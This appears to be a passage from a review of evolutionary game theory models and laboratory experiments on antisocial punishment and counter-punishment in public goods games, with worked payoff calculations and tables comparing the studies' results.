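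Cooperation can emerge even if nobody punishes refusals at first. In a population of donors who never help, opportunistic defectors behave like everyone else, so they can spread by chance. Once they are common, a recipient who punishes refusals receives help from them. The process can also reverse, though rarely. If everyone comes to help unconditionally, recipients have no need to punish, and once punishers disappear, defectors can spread.

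These results held when one update in ten was a random change of strategy. People who punish defectors receive help that others do not, so this punishment does not depend on mutation to supply punishers. Hilbe and Traulsen report that punishment of defectors also survives if every punished donor retaliates. If retaliation raises γ to 3, the threshold rises from 20 to 43 percent.

The model relies on donors being able to learn how recipients behave. Hilbe and Traulsen found that moderate mistakes about reputations did not change the result, but they did not let recipients make empty threats of punishment. Larger groups also need more information, which may be why large societies tend to rely on central institutions.

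### When players can see the institution

Players may find it easier to see whether an institution exists than to learn every other player's habits. In García and Traulsen's 2019 model of pool punishment, players can commit money to a fund that fines defectors, a fund that fines cooperators, both or neither. A fund operates if at least one group member supports it, and each additional supporter increases the fine.

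Players then see which funds exist and decide whether to contribute. A strategy specifies whether to contribute in each of four cases: neither fund exists, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. This gives 16 rules for contributing, which combine with the four choices about support to make 64 strategies. The loner strategy brings the total to 65. In this version of the game, a contribution benefits only the other members of the group.

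The population settles into a stable mixture of two types. Supporters pay γ for the fund that fines defectors, and they contribute. Opportunists support no fund and contribute only if that fund exists. In groups of five, with r = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.7, a supporter always earns 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four is a supporter and nothing otherwise. If x is the share of opportunists, the two types earn the same when

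2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3

This gives x = 0.77. Only 23 percent of players support the fund, but 73 percent of groups contain at least one supporter, and everyone in those groups contributes. The opportunists are second-order free-riders, but because they contribute only when there is a fund, they also give supporters a reason to finance it.

Players who defect and support the fund that fines contributors cannot invade this mixture. In a group with one supporter of the fund that fines defectors, such a player collects 3 from the others' contributions, pays 0.7 to support its own fund and loses 1.5 to the fine. That leaves 0.8, which is less than the 1.3 that the residents earn.

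If the funds are hidden, players cannot make their contributions depend on them, and the stable mixture disappears. The population cycles instead. Cooperators replace loners, then give way to either ordinary defectors or defectors who also fine contributors, and loners eventually take over again. Loners average 46 percent of the population, so cooperators average less than 54 percent.

Most of the harm to cooperation comes from hiding the fund that fines defectors, because opportunists can no longer respond to it. García and Traulsen blame the collapse on the fund that fines contributors, but when they removed that fund from the hidden version, average cooperation was only about 6 percentage points higher and the population still cycled.

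The model also assumes that an established fund always fines the right people. If a fund meant to punish defectors often fined contributors by mistake, it would give people less reason to contribute.

### Which strategies belong in the model?

Several theorists argue that a model should include every possible strategy. *The evolution of punishing institutions* (2020) states that there is no prior reason to leave antisocial punishers out. García and Traulsen add that a behaviour should be absent only because it lost in competition, not because the modeller excluded it. The argument is a good one, since the drop from 87 to 34 percent in Rand and Nowak's results shows how much an apparently harmless exclusion can matter.

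A set of strategies is complete only for a particular game. Rand and Nowak's 24 strategies cover every combination of actions in a game where players know nothing about each other in advance. If players can see a punishment fund, they need strategies that respond to it, and cooperation becomes stable again. Whether loners can punish also depends on the situation being modelled, so adding strategies cannot settle it. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) therefore generalizes too far when it concludes that antisocial punishment makes sanctions ineffective. That conclusion holds for anonymous voluntary games in which loners can punish, at least when fines are not very weak.

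The results of models that include every strategy also depend on how often each one arises. These models usually assume that a mutant is equally likely to adopt any strategy, so people who punish cooperators arise by mutation as often as people who punish defectors. When mutation is rare, this assumption affects how long each stage of the cycle lasts. If few new loners were inclined to punish cooperators, populations of loners would usually have no protection against cooperators, who would replace them sooner.

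The assumption matters even more when mutation is frequent. Suppose a share p of the population punishes defectors and a share s punishes cooperators, and that these habits do not depend on whether a person contributes. Cooperators then earn more than defectors if

(n − 1)(p − s)β > Fc

In Hauser and colleagues' example, the share of players who punish defectors (p) needs to exceed the share who punish cooperators (s) by only about 11 percentage points for cooperation to be advantageous. If half of the players punish defectors, cooperation is advantageous as long as fewer than about 39 percent punish cooperators. The two kinds of punishment cancel exactly only when they are equally common.

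The first round of punishment in the 16 cities gives some idea of how common each habit is before players have learned from the game. Rand and Nowak reanalysed those data and found that players in 11 cities were significantly more likely to punish lower contributors than people who had given at least as much as the punisher. In the other five, the difference was not significant. Equal frequencies may therefore be a fair assumption for Muscat or Minsk, but not for Boston or Nottingham.

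## Antisocial punishers in populations with neighbours or groups

In Rand and Nowak's 24-strategy model, anyone may meet anyone, and cooperation fell from 87 to 34 percent once every type could punish. Most people, however, deal mainly with the same neighbours or colleagues, and theorists expected this to favour the punishment of defectors.

When players on a large square grid interact with their four nearest neighbours and tend to copy a neighbour who earns more, successful strategies spread to adjacent squares. Cooperators then end up beside other cooperators and benefit from one another's contributions. A punisher inside such a cluster has no defectors to punish, so it gives up none of its earnings. Cooperators who never punish may form their own clusters, but they face defectors without a punisher's help, so evolution need not favour them over punishers. *Punish, but not too hard* (2010)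 reports that punishers lose in well-mixed populations but can spread when players interact locally.

Like the well-mixed models, these early spatial models left out punishment of cooperators. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, for example, includes "immoralists", who defect and punish other defectors, but no player can fine a cooperator.

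### Cooperators who cannot get started

Rand, Armao, Nakamaru and Ohtsuki (2010) removed this restriction in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation*. An earlier model by Nakamaru and Iwasa had four types of player: cooperators and defectors who punish defectors, and cooperators and defectors who punish nobody. It compared viability updating, in which payoffs affect only a player's chance of survival, with fertility updating, in which they affect only a player's reproductive success. In that model, defectors who punished other defectors helped punishing cooperators to spread on a grid under both rules.

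In Rand and colleagues' model, players on a grid played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player version of the public goods game, and could punish cooperators. According to Hauser and colleagues' summary, cooperative mutants could then no longer invade a population of defectors under viability updating.

A newly arrived cooperator with four antisocial punishers as neighbours receives four fines, while each neighbour pays only one fee. If the cooperator punishes them in return, it also pays four fees, and each neighbour receives one fine. When the fine and fee are equal, a case that Rand and colleagues considered, the cooperator loses four times as much to punishment as each neighbour does, so it is likely to die first. Under viability updating, a punisher can also benefit directly from harming a neighbour, because if the neighbour dies, the punisher's offspring may fill the empty square.

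Rand and colleagues still expected that selection would favour punishing defectors in a population divided into groups, because groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors.

### Groups that form, grow and break up

Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, tested that expectation. Their population of 500 individuals splits at random into groups of n founders. Each group plays a public goods game, punishes and reproduces for T generations. All the groups then dissolve into a common pool, so groups that have grown larger make up more of it. The model scales the pool back to 500 before new groups form.

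The model has four types, which start out equally common:

- plain cooperators, who contribute and never punish
- plain defectors, who do neither
- punishing cooperators, who contribute and punish defectors
- antisocial punishers, who defect and punish cooperators

A contributor gives up 0.1 and the multiplier r is 9, so in groups of fewer than nine, players get back more from their own contribution than they put in. A player's fine is 0.5 times the share of the group that punishes that player, and the fee for punishing is 0.1 times the share of the group that the player punishes.

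When groups dissolved after every generation, the results were as follows:

| Who can punish | Largest group in which cooperation evolved |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 |
| Only cooperators | 13 |
| Only defectors | 6 |
| Both | 8 |

In groups of seven or eight, punishment by defectors alone therefore eliminates cooperation that would have evolved without punishment. Even in smaller groups, cooperators must be common at the start. By Powers and colleagues' formula, cooperators who don't punish replace antisocial punishers in groups of five only if they start as more than two-thirds of the population, even though a contributor's own share of the benefit covers its contribution. When both cooperators and defectors could punish, the effects of their punishment cancelled out, and the outcome depended only on group size.

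Groups that stay together longer can sustain cooperation at larger sizes. A large group containing only punishing cooperators and plain defectors moves towards full cooperation if punishing cooperators start as more than one-third of the group. A fully cooperative group grows 2.8-fold per generation, compared with 2-fold for a group of defectors, so after five generations it is more than five times as large as the group of defectors. The whole population can therefore become cooperative even if only a few groups start above the one-third threshold.

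Antisocial punishers raise that threshold. Powers and colleagues put it at 5/12 and report the same figure when the other three types are equally common. But their payoffs imply a threshold of 7/12 when antisocial punishers are the only rivals, and 5/12 is then the share of antisocial punishers at the threshold.

Even the lower figure makes a large difference. If a quarter of the population are cooperators who punish, about 16 percent of random groups of twelve start with more than one-third of them, but only 5 percent start with more than 5/12. In groups of 48, the shares are about 7 percent and 0.4 percent. Keeping groups together for longer cannot help much if hardly any groups start above the threshold.

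The damage depends on the size of the fine. With the fee at 0.1, adding antisocial punishers did not change the range of group sizes when the fine was below 0.4, but changed it more as the fine rose above that. The damage also depends on the assumption that all four types start equally common. Like the equal mutation rates in the well-mixed models, this assumption may be more realistic for Muscat, where antisocial punishment was common in experiments, than for Boston, where it was rare.

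Group structure did help punishing cooperators against second-order free-riders, who cooperate but don't punish. In a well-mixed version of the model, these free-riders undermined the punishers, as usual. In small groups, the two types of cooperator could coexist because groups with many defectors produced fewer offspring.

### A moving layer of defectors

Antisocial punishers, like prosocial ones, have second-order free-riders. Plain defectors benefit when antisocial punishers drive cooperators away, without bearing the burden of punishing. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, found that this free-riding can restore cooperation when players interact with their neighbours on a grid.

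Their model has the same four types. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each of the four neighbours. A contribution costs 1. In each group, a player pays a fine of a quarter of β for each of the other four members who punishes them, up to β. The fee, γ, works the same way. Players usually copy a neighbour who earns more, but sometimes copy one who earns less.

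When r is 3.8, cooperators can survive without punishment by forming clusters, and antisocial punishers rarely matter. At a punishment cost of γ = 0.4, punishing cooperators replace plain cooperators once the fine β exceeds 0.229, and defectors disappear once it exceeds 0.361. Antisocial punishers survive only in a small parameter region where γ is very low. For example, at γ = 0.02 they begin to replace plain defectors at β = 0.284, but punishing cooperators eliminate the antisocial punishers when the fine is somewhat larger.

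When r is 3, cooperators cannot survive by clustering alone. If the population contains only punishing cooperators and antisocial punishers, the antisocial punishers win whatever the fine and the fee. But if it also contains cooperators and defectors who don't punish, punishing cooperators can take over completely.

The payoffs explain why plain defectors are easier to defeat. Take β = 0.8 and γ = 0.36, values at which punishing cooperators win, and consider two players facing each other across a straight border. Over their five groups, they lose these amounts to punishment:

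| Type facing the punishing cooperator | Punishing cooperator's loss | Defector's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain defector | 0.63 | 1.40 |
| Antisocial punisher | 2.03 | 2.03 |

When a punishing cooperator meets a plain defector, the cooperator loses only the fees for punishing and the defector loses only the fines. If it meets an antisocial punisher instead, each punishes the other and loses both fees and fines, so punishment gives neither an advantage.

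In Szolnoki and Perc's simulation, the takeover then proceeds in stages:

1. From a random start, both types of cooperator almost die out, because they have not yet formed clusters.
2. A small cluster of punishing cooperators survives inside an area of plain defectors and grows at their expense.
3. Where the remaining plain defectors meet antisocial punishers close to the cluster, the antisocial punishers pay fees for punishing cooperators. The plain defectors pay no fees, earn more and spread outwards.
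4. The punishing cooperators follow behind, so a thin layer of plain defectors always separates them from the antisocial punishers.
5. Once the antisocial punishers are gone, the punishing cooperators replace the layer as well.

Szolnoki and Perc checked this by placing two clusters of punishing cooperators, one large and one small, among antisocial punishers. The small cluster was surrounded by a layer of plain defectors and grew until it filled the grid. The large cluster had no such layer and shrank.

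If the fee is very low relative to the fine, antisocial punishers win, because plain defectors gain little by avoiding the fee. At somewhat higher fees, three types replace one another in a cycle: punishing cooperators replace plain defectors, plain defectors replace antisocial punishers near cooperators, and antisocial punishers replace punishing cooperators. Szolnoki and Perc show such a cycle at β = 0.52 and γ = 0.065. At still higher fees, punishing cooperators take over, as at β = 0.8 with γ = 0.3 or 0.36. But if the fee is too high relative to the fine, punishing cooperators cannot defeat even plain defectors, and cooperation disappears.

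The rescue also needs a large population. On a grid of 640,000 players, punishing cooperators only just survived the early stage, and some simulations used up to 36 million players. Szolnoki and Perc treat failures on smaller grids as misleading, because a successful cluster needs to form only once in a large enough population. This is reasonable for finding which strategy ultimately wins. But a village or a company has far fewer members, so the early extinction of cooperators may be the more realistic prediction there.

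Szolnoki and Perc expect the mechanism to work on other networks as long as players have a limited number of stable connections. Amor and Fort (2011) studied players who move around continuously. Cooperation could win even when both cooperators and defectors punished, but if players moved a lot, occasional punishment was no longer enough to prevent defection.

### When punishers pay into a fund

Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, replaced individual fines with two funds. Punishing cooperators pay into one that mainly targets defectors, and antisocial punishers pay into one that mainly targets cooperators. Each payment of c′ provides ρc′ in fines, divided among the targets in the group. A fraction α of each fund is used to fine people who made the same choice about contributing as its payers but did not pay into it.

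In groups of nine, with c = c′ = 1, a well-mixed population that started with equal numbers of each type ended up as follows:

| Return on contributions, r | Effect of the funds, ρ | Type that took over |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 9 | Low | Plain defectors |
| Above about 9 | Low | Plain cooperators |
| Low | High | Antisocial punishers |
| High enough, but possibly below 9 | High | Punishing cooperators |

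Cooperators who punished did best when paying into the fund cost about as much as contributing. Antisocial punishers took over if it cost very little, and neither kind of punishment evolved if it cost too much or if α was close to 0 or 1. In a variant where punishers received any money that the fund did not need for fines, both kinds of punishment evolved more easily, even with α = 0.

Salahshour concludes that punishment can promote cooperation without any of the mechanisms that usually support it, such as groups, networks or reputation. The conclusion depends on how the model turns payoffs into offspring. Each player's expected number of offspring is proportional to the exponential of its payoff, so one very good result can outweigh several bad ones. Take r = 5, ρ = 5 and α = 0.5, and suppose a player is equally likely to join either of these groups:

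| Other eight members | Punishing cooperator's payoff | Antisocial punisher's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 punishing and 2 plain cooperators, 1 antisocial punisher, 1 plain defector | 1.53 | −1.00 |
| 1 punishing and 1 plain cooperator, 4 antisocial punishers, 2 plain defectors | −3.67 | −0.25 |
| Average payoff | −1.07 | −0.62 |
| Average of the exponentials | 2.33 | 0.57 |

The antisocial punisher has the higher average payoff, but the punishing cooperator leaves about four times as many offspring. In a group of cooperators, both get a large pot, but the punishing cooperator is fined lightly and the antisocial punisher heavily. If offspring depended on average payoffs, the two funds would cancel from an equal start, and defectors would keep their usual advantage for any r below 9. Chance differences between groups therefore have some of the same effect as lasting groups in other models.

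The outcome also depends on the starting population. When r is below 9, populations of plain defectors, antisocial punishers and punishing cooperators are all stable, so punishing cooperators cannot invade an established population of antisocial punishers even if r is high.

Salahshour also ran the model on a grid of 40,000 players with eight neighbours each. On the grid, cooperators who punished defectors replaced antisocial punishers at much lower values of r than they did without it. But for most values of r, the funds had to be more effective before either kind of punishment evolved.

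In one run with r = 4 and ρ = 3.47, antisocial punishers grew fastest at first. Punishing cooperators then formed small blocks and drove out both types of defector by sharing the benefits of cooperation and avoiding fines, without needing a protective layer. Plain cooperators slowly replaced the punishing cooperators, and a few defectors survived in narrow bands among the plain cooperators.

### Why the models disagree

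| | Rand and colleagues | Powers and colleagues | Szolnoki and Perc | Salahshour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who meets whom | Neighbours on a grid | Temporary random groups | Neighbours on a grid | Random groups, or neighbours on a grid |
| Players per game | 2 | Varies | 5 | 9 |
| Starting point | Cooperative mutants among defectors | Four equally common types | Four equally common types, or prepared areas | Four equally common types |
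| How strategies spread | Low earners die sooner | Growth in proportion to payoff | Players copy neighbours | Offspring rise exponentially with payoff |
| Cost of punishing | Includes a case where fee equals fine | Fee is one-fifth of the fine | Varies | Fixed payment into a fund |
| Effect of antisocial punishers | Block invasion by cooperators | Reduce the group size that can sustain cooperation | Often lose to plain defectors | Win when r is low and the funds are effective |

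Szolnoki and Perc reached the opposite result from Rand and colleagues, and they attribute the earlier result to small grids and its sensitivity to the starting mix of strategies. The update rule does not by itself explain the difference, because Szolnoki and Perc repeated their simulation with viability updating and got the same outcome as before, only more slowly.

The starting point probably also matters because a lone cooperator surrounded by antisocial punishers has no plain defectors between it and them, whereas a random start on a large grid produces many areas of plain defectors. Both results can therefore be correct, since antisocial punishers can stop a single cooperator but not a cluster already surrounded by plain defectors.

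The fee for punishing may matter as much as grid size. If the fee equals the fine, a punishing cooperator on a straight border loses as much as the plain defector opposite. Punishing then gives the cooperator no advantage, and the cluster that starts the takeover would not grow when r is 3. Szolnoki and Perc do not separate this effect from that of grid size, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the disagreement.

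The lack of a lasting border can explain why antisocial punishers do more harm in temporary groups. The set of strategies cannot explain it, because both Powers and colleagues and Szolnoki and Perc include plain defectors. In Powers and colleagues' model, plain defectors also have an advantage over antisocial punishers, but they cannot form a layer between antisocial punishers and cooperators because the groups regularly dissolve and mix. A higher fee does not have the same benefit there either, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 in a large group would increase the share of punishing cooperators needed to defeat plain defectors from one-third to one-half.

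Group size matters mainly through r/n, the part of each contribution that returns to the contributor. In Powers and colleagues' model, when groups dissolved every generation and both cooperators and defectors could punish, cooperation evolved only if r/n was above 1. Punishing cooperators could win at 0.6 in Szolnoki and Perc's model, and cooperation won at 0.44 in a run on Salahshour's grid. Lasting neighbourhoods can therefore support cooperation where brief random groups cannot, though Salahshour's model also differs in using funds instead of individual fines.

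How new strategies arise is harder to compare across models. Powers and colleagues and Salahshour include mutation, while Szolnoki and Perc rely on copying alone. *Strict or Graduated Punishment* points out that models of antisocial punishment usually let mutation turn a non-punisher into a full punisher in one step. If offspring differ only slightly from their parents, the outcome may depend on where the population starts and how large the mutations are.

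All four models also fix in advance whom each type punishes, so they cannot represent a defector who punishes a cooperator only after being fined by that cooperator. *Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference solves the problem* (2026) instead makes punishment depend on players' relative payoffs, and finds that antisocial punishment then has no evolutionary advantage.

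## Retaliation against those who punish

Counter-punishment makes it more expensive to enforce cooperation. If a punisher expects counter-punishment with probability q, and it takes as much as an ordinary fine, the average cost of fining one defector is

γ + qβ

instead of γ.

In the earlier five-player game, a free-rider gains 14. Suppose that each fine takes 6 from the defector and costs the punisher 2, and that the four cooperators would pay at most 2.5, 3, 5 and 8 to fine a defector. Without retaliation, all four punish, so the defector loses 24 and would have done better by contributing.

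If defectors retaliate against a quarter of all fines, the expected cost of punishing rises to 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.5, so two of the cooperators stop. The other two take 12 from the defector, who also spends 1 on average on retaliation. The defector loses 13 but still comes out 1 ahead by free-riding. The threat of retaliation halves the number of fines and makes free-riding profitable again, even though most fines go unanswered.

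Kamei and Putterman's *In Broad Daylight* traces the concern about retaliation to John Locke, who warned that "resistance many times makes the punishment dangerous". Locke concluded that because of this danger, people willingly leave punishment to the state.

### Experiments in which players could strike back

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a stage to Fehr and Gächter's first experiment. After the usual punishment stage, players learned how many punishment points each of the others had assigned to them, and could then punish only those who had punished them. Students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played ten periods with both kinds of punishment and ten with neither. In separate control sessions, students could punish but not retaliate. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

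| Groups | No punishment | With counter-punishment | Control: no punishment | Control: punishment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3.54 | 8.37 | 6.35 | 14.78 |
| Reshuffled | 3.59 | 3.77 | 6.90 | 10.40 |

The figure of 3.77 looks like an error. The same table gives averages for the three sessions behind it, which had 12 students each, and the mean of those averages is 5.03. If the session averages are right, contributions rose by 40 percent, not the 5 percent that Nikiforakis reports. The rise in the control session, 51 percent, would then be only somewhat larger.

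The trend over time is better evidence of harm. In fixed groups with counter-punishment, contributions started at about 12 tokens and fell to about 3 by the last period. In the fixed-group control session, contributions were still at 12.5 tokens in the last period, though that session had only three groups.

Players retaliated after 25 percent of the 136 punishments in reshuffled groups and 30 percent of the 91 in fixed groups. Most who retaliated punished at least as severely as they had been punished. These shares probably understate the threat, because cooperators may have avoided punishing the people they thought most likely to retaliate. Players used only 13 percent of their opportunities to punish. They punished significantly less often than Fehr and Gächter's students had, even though low contributions gave them more reason to punish.

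In one fixed group, three members contributed all 20 tokens for most of the game, while the fourth never gave more than 13. The three punished little and cut their contributions sharply from the seventh period on.

Punishment also became less effective. Only about 30 percent of punished players raised their next contribution, compared with 89 percent in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups and 78 percent in their reshuffled ones. Nikiforakis suggests that free-riders noticed how reluctant the cooperators were to punish and expected cooperation to collapse anyway. Average earnings were lower than without punishment in six of the ten periods in fixed groups and in nine in reshuffled groups. The gap closed towards the end, when players had mostly stopped contributing and punishing.

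### Separating revenge from other punishment

Players can use a second round of punishment to take revenge, but also to punish people who fined a cooperator or failed to fine a free-rider. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated these uses by varying what players learned between rounds. The 120 students, in Rennes, played 20 periods in fixed groups of four, with the same rules for contributions and fines as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

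| Rounds of punishment | What players learned about earlier rounds | Average contribution | Points each player assigned per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 15.49 | 1.51 |
| 2 | Who had punished the others | 16.17 | 1.02 |
| 2 | Who had punished them | 7.21 | 1.11 |
| 2 | Everything | 10.59 | 1.03 |
| 5 | Everything | 9.93 | 4.11 |

When players learned only who had punished them, they contributed less than half as much as players with a single round of punishment (p < 0.01). They earned an average of 19.94 tokens per period. A group in which nobody contributed or punished would have earned 20, so fines and fees used up everything cooperation had produced.

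Full information about a second round did less damage. Contributions were about 5 tokens lower than with one round, but the difference was only weakly significant (p < 0.10), and earnings did not differ significantly. Six groups in each condition were too few to measure such differences precisely.

Retaliation also discouraged later punishment. Among players who had punished more than their group's average and knew only who had punished them, each point of counter-punishment reduced the punishment they gave in the next period by about half a point. This supports the explanation that cooperators stop punishing because retaliation lowers their payoffs.

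With five rounds of punishment, players could retaliate against each other repeatedly. In one group, a player who had contributed 15 tokens assigned a point to a player who had contributed 5. The low contributor sent a point back, the high contributor answered with two, and they exchanged one more point and then two more before the period ended. Across all groups with five rounds, fines alone took about 41 percent of what players had earned before punishment. Average earnings stayed below 20 throughout and were significantly lower than in every other condition.

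Some players may have saved their punishment for the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe a jump in punishment in that round, but according to the labels in their table, punishment peaked in the first round.

Playing for longer does not seem to solve the problem. Fehr and Gächter's groups needed several periods before punishment raised earnings, so a longer game might have allowed groups to recover from early feuds. Engelmann and Nikiforakis let groups play for 30 periods. Punishment raised earnings when players could not retaliate, but when they could, earnings were not systematically higher than in groups without punishment.

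### What teams said before they retaliated

Contributions and fines do not show why someone retaliates. For more direct evidence, Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, had teams of three make joint decisions and recorded their conversations. In the experiment, 336 students in York played either as individuals or in teams that each acted as a single player. Four individuals or four teams formed a group for 15 periods. Before each decision, team members chatted online for a minute and submitted one proposal each. The middle proposal became the team's decision.

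Punishers spent 1 point for every 3 they took away, and those they punished could strike back at the same rate. Individuals and teams both contributed more with punishment than without it, but neither difference was significant. The table shows average losses in points.

| | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to punishment after contributing less than the group average | 2.44 | 1.51 |
| Lost to punishment after contributing at least the average | 0.45 | 0.32 |
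| Lost to counter-punishment after punishing a low contributor | 1.93 | 1.73 |
| Lost to counter-punishment after punishing anyone else | 2.93 | 1.33 |

Although the first punishments were well targeted, people who had punished a free-rider did not suffer significantly less retaliation than people who had punished a cooperator. Among teams they suffered slightly more, though the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.068). Deserving a fine therefore did not seem to make free-riders more willing to accept it.

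Two coders read the conversations independently and marked the motives that appeared in each. Kamei and Tabero then tested which motives predicted the decisions. Teams punished more when members complained about a low contribution or expressed anger or enjoyment, and less when members were content with what the others had given. Only one motive, an emotional reaction to having been punished, predicted counter-punishment.

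This is good evidence that anger often accompanies retaliation, but it does not rule out calculation. The coders applied the label only when someone proposed striking back for an emotional reason, so it was almost bound to predict counter-punishment. Teams also had little strategic reason to retaliate, because the program gave players new letters every period and a team could not build a reputation for hitting back. Where people know each other, a free-rider might retaliate without anger, to deter future punishment.

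### When everyone sees the full record

Kamei and Putterman suspected that earlier experiments had encouraged revenge. Players who learn only who punished them, and can then punish only those people, may think the experimenter expects them to retaliate. Kamei and Putterman therefore compared several versions of a 15-period game. In some versions, players knew only about punishment aimed at them, while in others they saw every punishment in the group and could respond by punishing anyone. The versions also differed in whether players kept the same identifying number throughout, whether the screen showed past behaviour, and whether each period had a separate stage for responding to punishment.

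The additional opportunities to punish did harm in only one version, which resembled Nikiforakis's experiment. It had private information, a separate stage for striking back and no displayed history. The version with a separate stage, full information, permanent player numbers and a displayed history produced significantly higher contributions and earnings than a similar game with one round of punishment.

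Players in that version retaliated significantly less against people who had punished low contributors than against people who had punished high ones. In terms of the formula, q fell for the punishers who supported cooperation. Perhaps free-riders were embarrassed to avenge a deserved fine in front of the whole group, or feared that it would be held against them later. Punishment of those who had let free-riders off did not explain the higher cooperation, and there was little direct evidence that players punished those who had fined cooperators.

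The full-information groups in Rennes did not benefit in this way. Players there saw every punishment, but their labels changed each period, so others could no longer identify who had taken unjustified revenge. Lasting identities may therefore matter as much as the amount of information. This is hard to confirm, because the most successful version combined several features and Kamei and Putterman did not test every combination.

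Feuds also had fewer chances to escalate in Kamei and Putterman's experiment, because players had to decide on new contributions before they could continue one. The researchers acknowledge that their result may not hold where people can suspend the common project while they fight. In the Rennes experiment, where five rounds of punishment followed each contribution, players suffered heavy losses even with full information.

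### Retaliation in a large population

Retaliation also makes it harder for punishers to spread. In the earlier population of punishers and defectors, with a fine of 15 and a fee of 5, punishers took over if they started as more than 42.5 percent of the population. If defectors retaliate against a quarter of the fines, the same payoff calculation gives a threshold of 49 percent. If they retaliate against every fine, each punishment leaves both sides 20 poorer, and the threshold is 58.75 percent.

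*Evolution of cooperation, punishment and retaliation* (Janssen, 2013) documents a simulation that Janssen and Bushman published in 2008. The simulation adds the option to retaliate to existing models in which individuals can cooperate and can punish others at a loss to themselves. With that option, neither cooperation nor punishment evolved in larger populations.

The rising threshold suggests one way population size could matter, though this is not Janssen's own explanation. The table shows how often a population starts above the threshold if each individual has a probability of one half of starting as a punisher.

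| Population | No retaliation (threshold 42.5%) | Every fine answered (threshold 58.75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 38% |
| 100 | 93% | 4% |

A small population can easily start with an unusually large share of punishers, but a large one rarely does, so its outcome depends much more on whether the average share is above or below the threshold.

In *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* (2012), Wolff objects that Janssen and Bushman take retaliation for granted, and argues that it could not have evolved in their setting. In a one-off encounter, for example, a defector who retaliates pays the fee and gains nothing, so defectors who accept the fine without retaliating earn more and replace the retaliators. Wolff therefore looks for conditions under which retaliation benefits the retaliator.

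### When retaliation pays

In Wolff's model, groups of three form at random from a very large population and stay together for several rounds. After each round, the group continues with probability w, so it lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A cooperator gives up c in a round to provide b/2 to each of the other two members. Wolff assumes that b/2 is larger than c, so two cooperators still gain when the third member free-rides. Players can then give up γ to reduce another member's payoff by β, and those they punish can retaliate on the same terms.

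The population contains four strategies:

- Punishing cooperators contribute and fine every free-rider. Once someone retaliates against them, they stop punishing and behave like conditional cooperators.
- Conditional cooperators never punish. They contribute as long as at least one other member contributed in the previous round.
- Reluctant cooperators start by free-riding and become conditional cooperators after a fine.
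- Retaliators never contribute and answer every fine.

Consider a retaliator in a group with two punishing cooperators. In the first round, it receives two fines and pays two fees to strike back, a loss of 2(β + γ). The other two then stop punishing, but each still has a contributing partner, so both keep contributing. The retaliator enjoys their contributions for the rest of the game without paying c. A population of punishing cooperators can therefore resist retaliators only if

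c/(1 − w) < 2(β + γ)

The left side is the total cost of contributing in every round, and the right side is the one-time cost of deterring the punishers. With c = 1, β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, retaliation benefits a free-rider once groups last more than four rounds on average. Long relationships usually help cooperation, but here they also give a free-rider more time to benefit from having deterred the punishers.

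If groups last long enough and b is large enough compared with c, defectors and conditional cooperators can live side by side. When conditional cooperators are common, a free-rider usually meets two of them, who support each other and let the free-rider benefit. When they are rarer, free-riders more often end up in groups where cooperation fails. The two sides earn the same when the share of conditional cooperators is

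[b − 2c + √(b² − 4c(b − c)/w)] / [2(b − c)]

With b = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.8, this is one half, so half of the players contribute in the first round. In later rounds, 37.5 percent contribute, because conditional cooperators whose partners both free-ride stop contributing.

Retaliators keep cooperators who punish from invading this mixture, because the punishers would waste fines on them. With the same fines and fees as before, this protection works as long as reluctant cooperators make up no more than about a quarter of the defectors. Above that share, cooperators who punish can invade, because many of the people they fine start to contribute.

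Punishers can still help a population reach the mixture. In this example, conditional cooperators cannot spread among defectors unless they start as more than one-sixth of the population. Wolff found that if many defectors are reluctant cooperators, punishing cooperators can spread first and make cooperation advantageous. Conditional cooperators then pass their threshold, and the punishers may die out once retaliators become common.

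Mutation limits how long punishment can sustain cooperation. When w is 0.6, groups last only two and a half rounds on average, and full cooperation can resist defectors if more than 62.5 percent of the population punishes. But conditional cooperators are second-order free-riders, so the share of punishers falls a little each time mutation produces defectors, and eventually defectors can invade. With moderate mutation, short periods of cooperation alternate with longer periods in which almost everyone defects.

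In the longer game, with w = 0.8, mutation raises cooperation instead, because it keeps reintroducing punishers who make reluctant cooperators contribute. With a mutation rate of 1 percent, 60.4 percent of players contribute in the first round and 52.9 percent in later rounds, compared with 50 and 37.5 percent without mutation.

The model depends on punishers giving up after a single act of revenge and on conditional cooperators tolerating one free-rider. If conditional cooperators contributed only if everyone else did, a retaliator would stop the punishers but also lose the cooperators' contributions. Wolff checked that several strategies left out of the model, including this stricter kind of cooperator, could not invade the states he found. His model omits mistakes and people who punish cooperators without provocation.

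The emotional motives in York are consistent with this account. A free-rider who retaliates in anger can discourage punishers just as well as one who plans it, so evolution could favour the anger for that effect.

### When onlookers penalise the enforcers

People who were not involved can also penalise a punisher. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, first posted in December 2025, models this in politics. In the model, defenders of democratic institutions do better than disruptors when they are the only two groups. A third group tolerates disruptors but penalises defenders for confronting them, for example by withdrawing support from an opposition party that protests when a leader packs a court.

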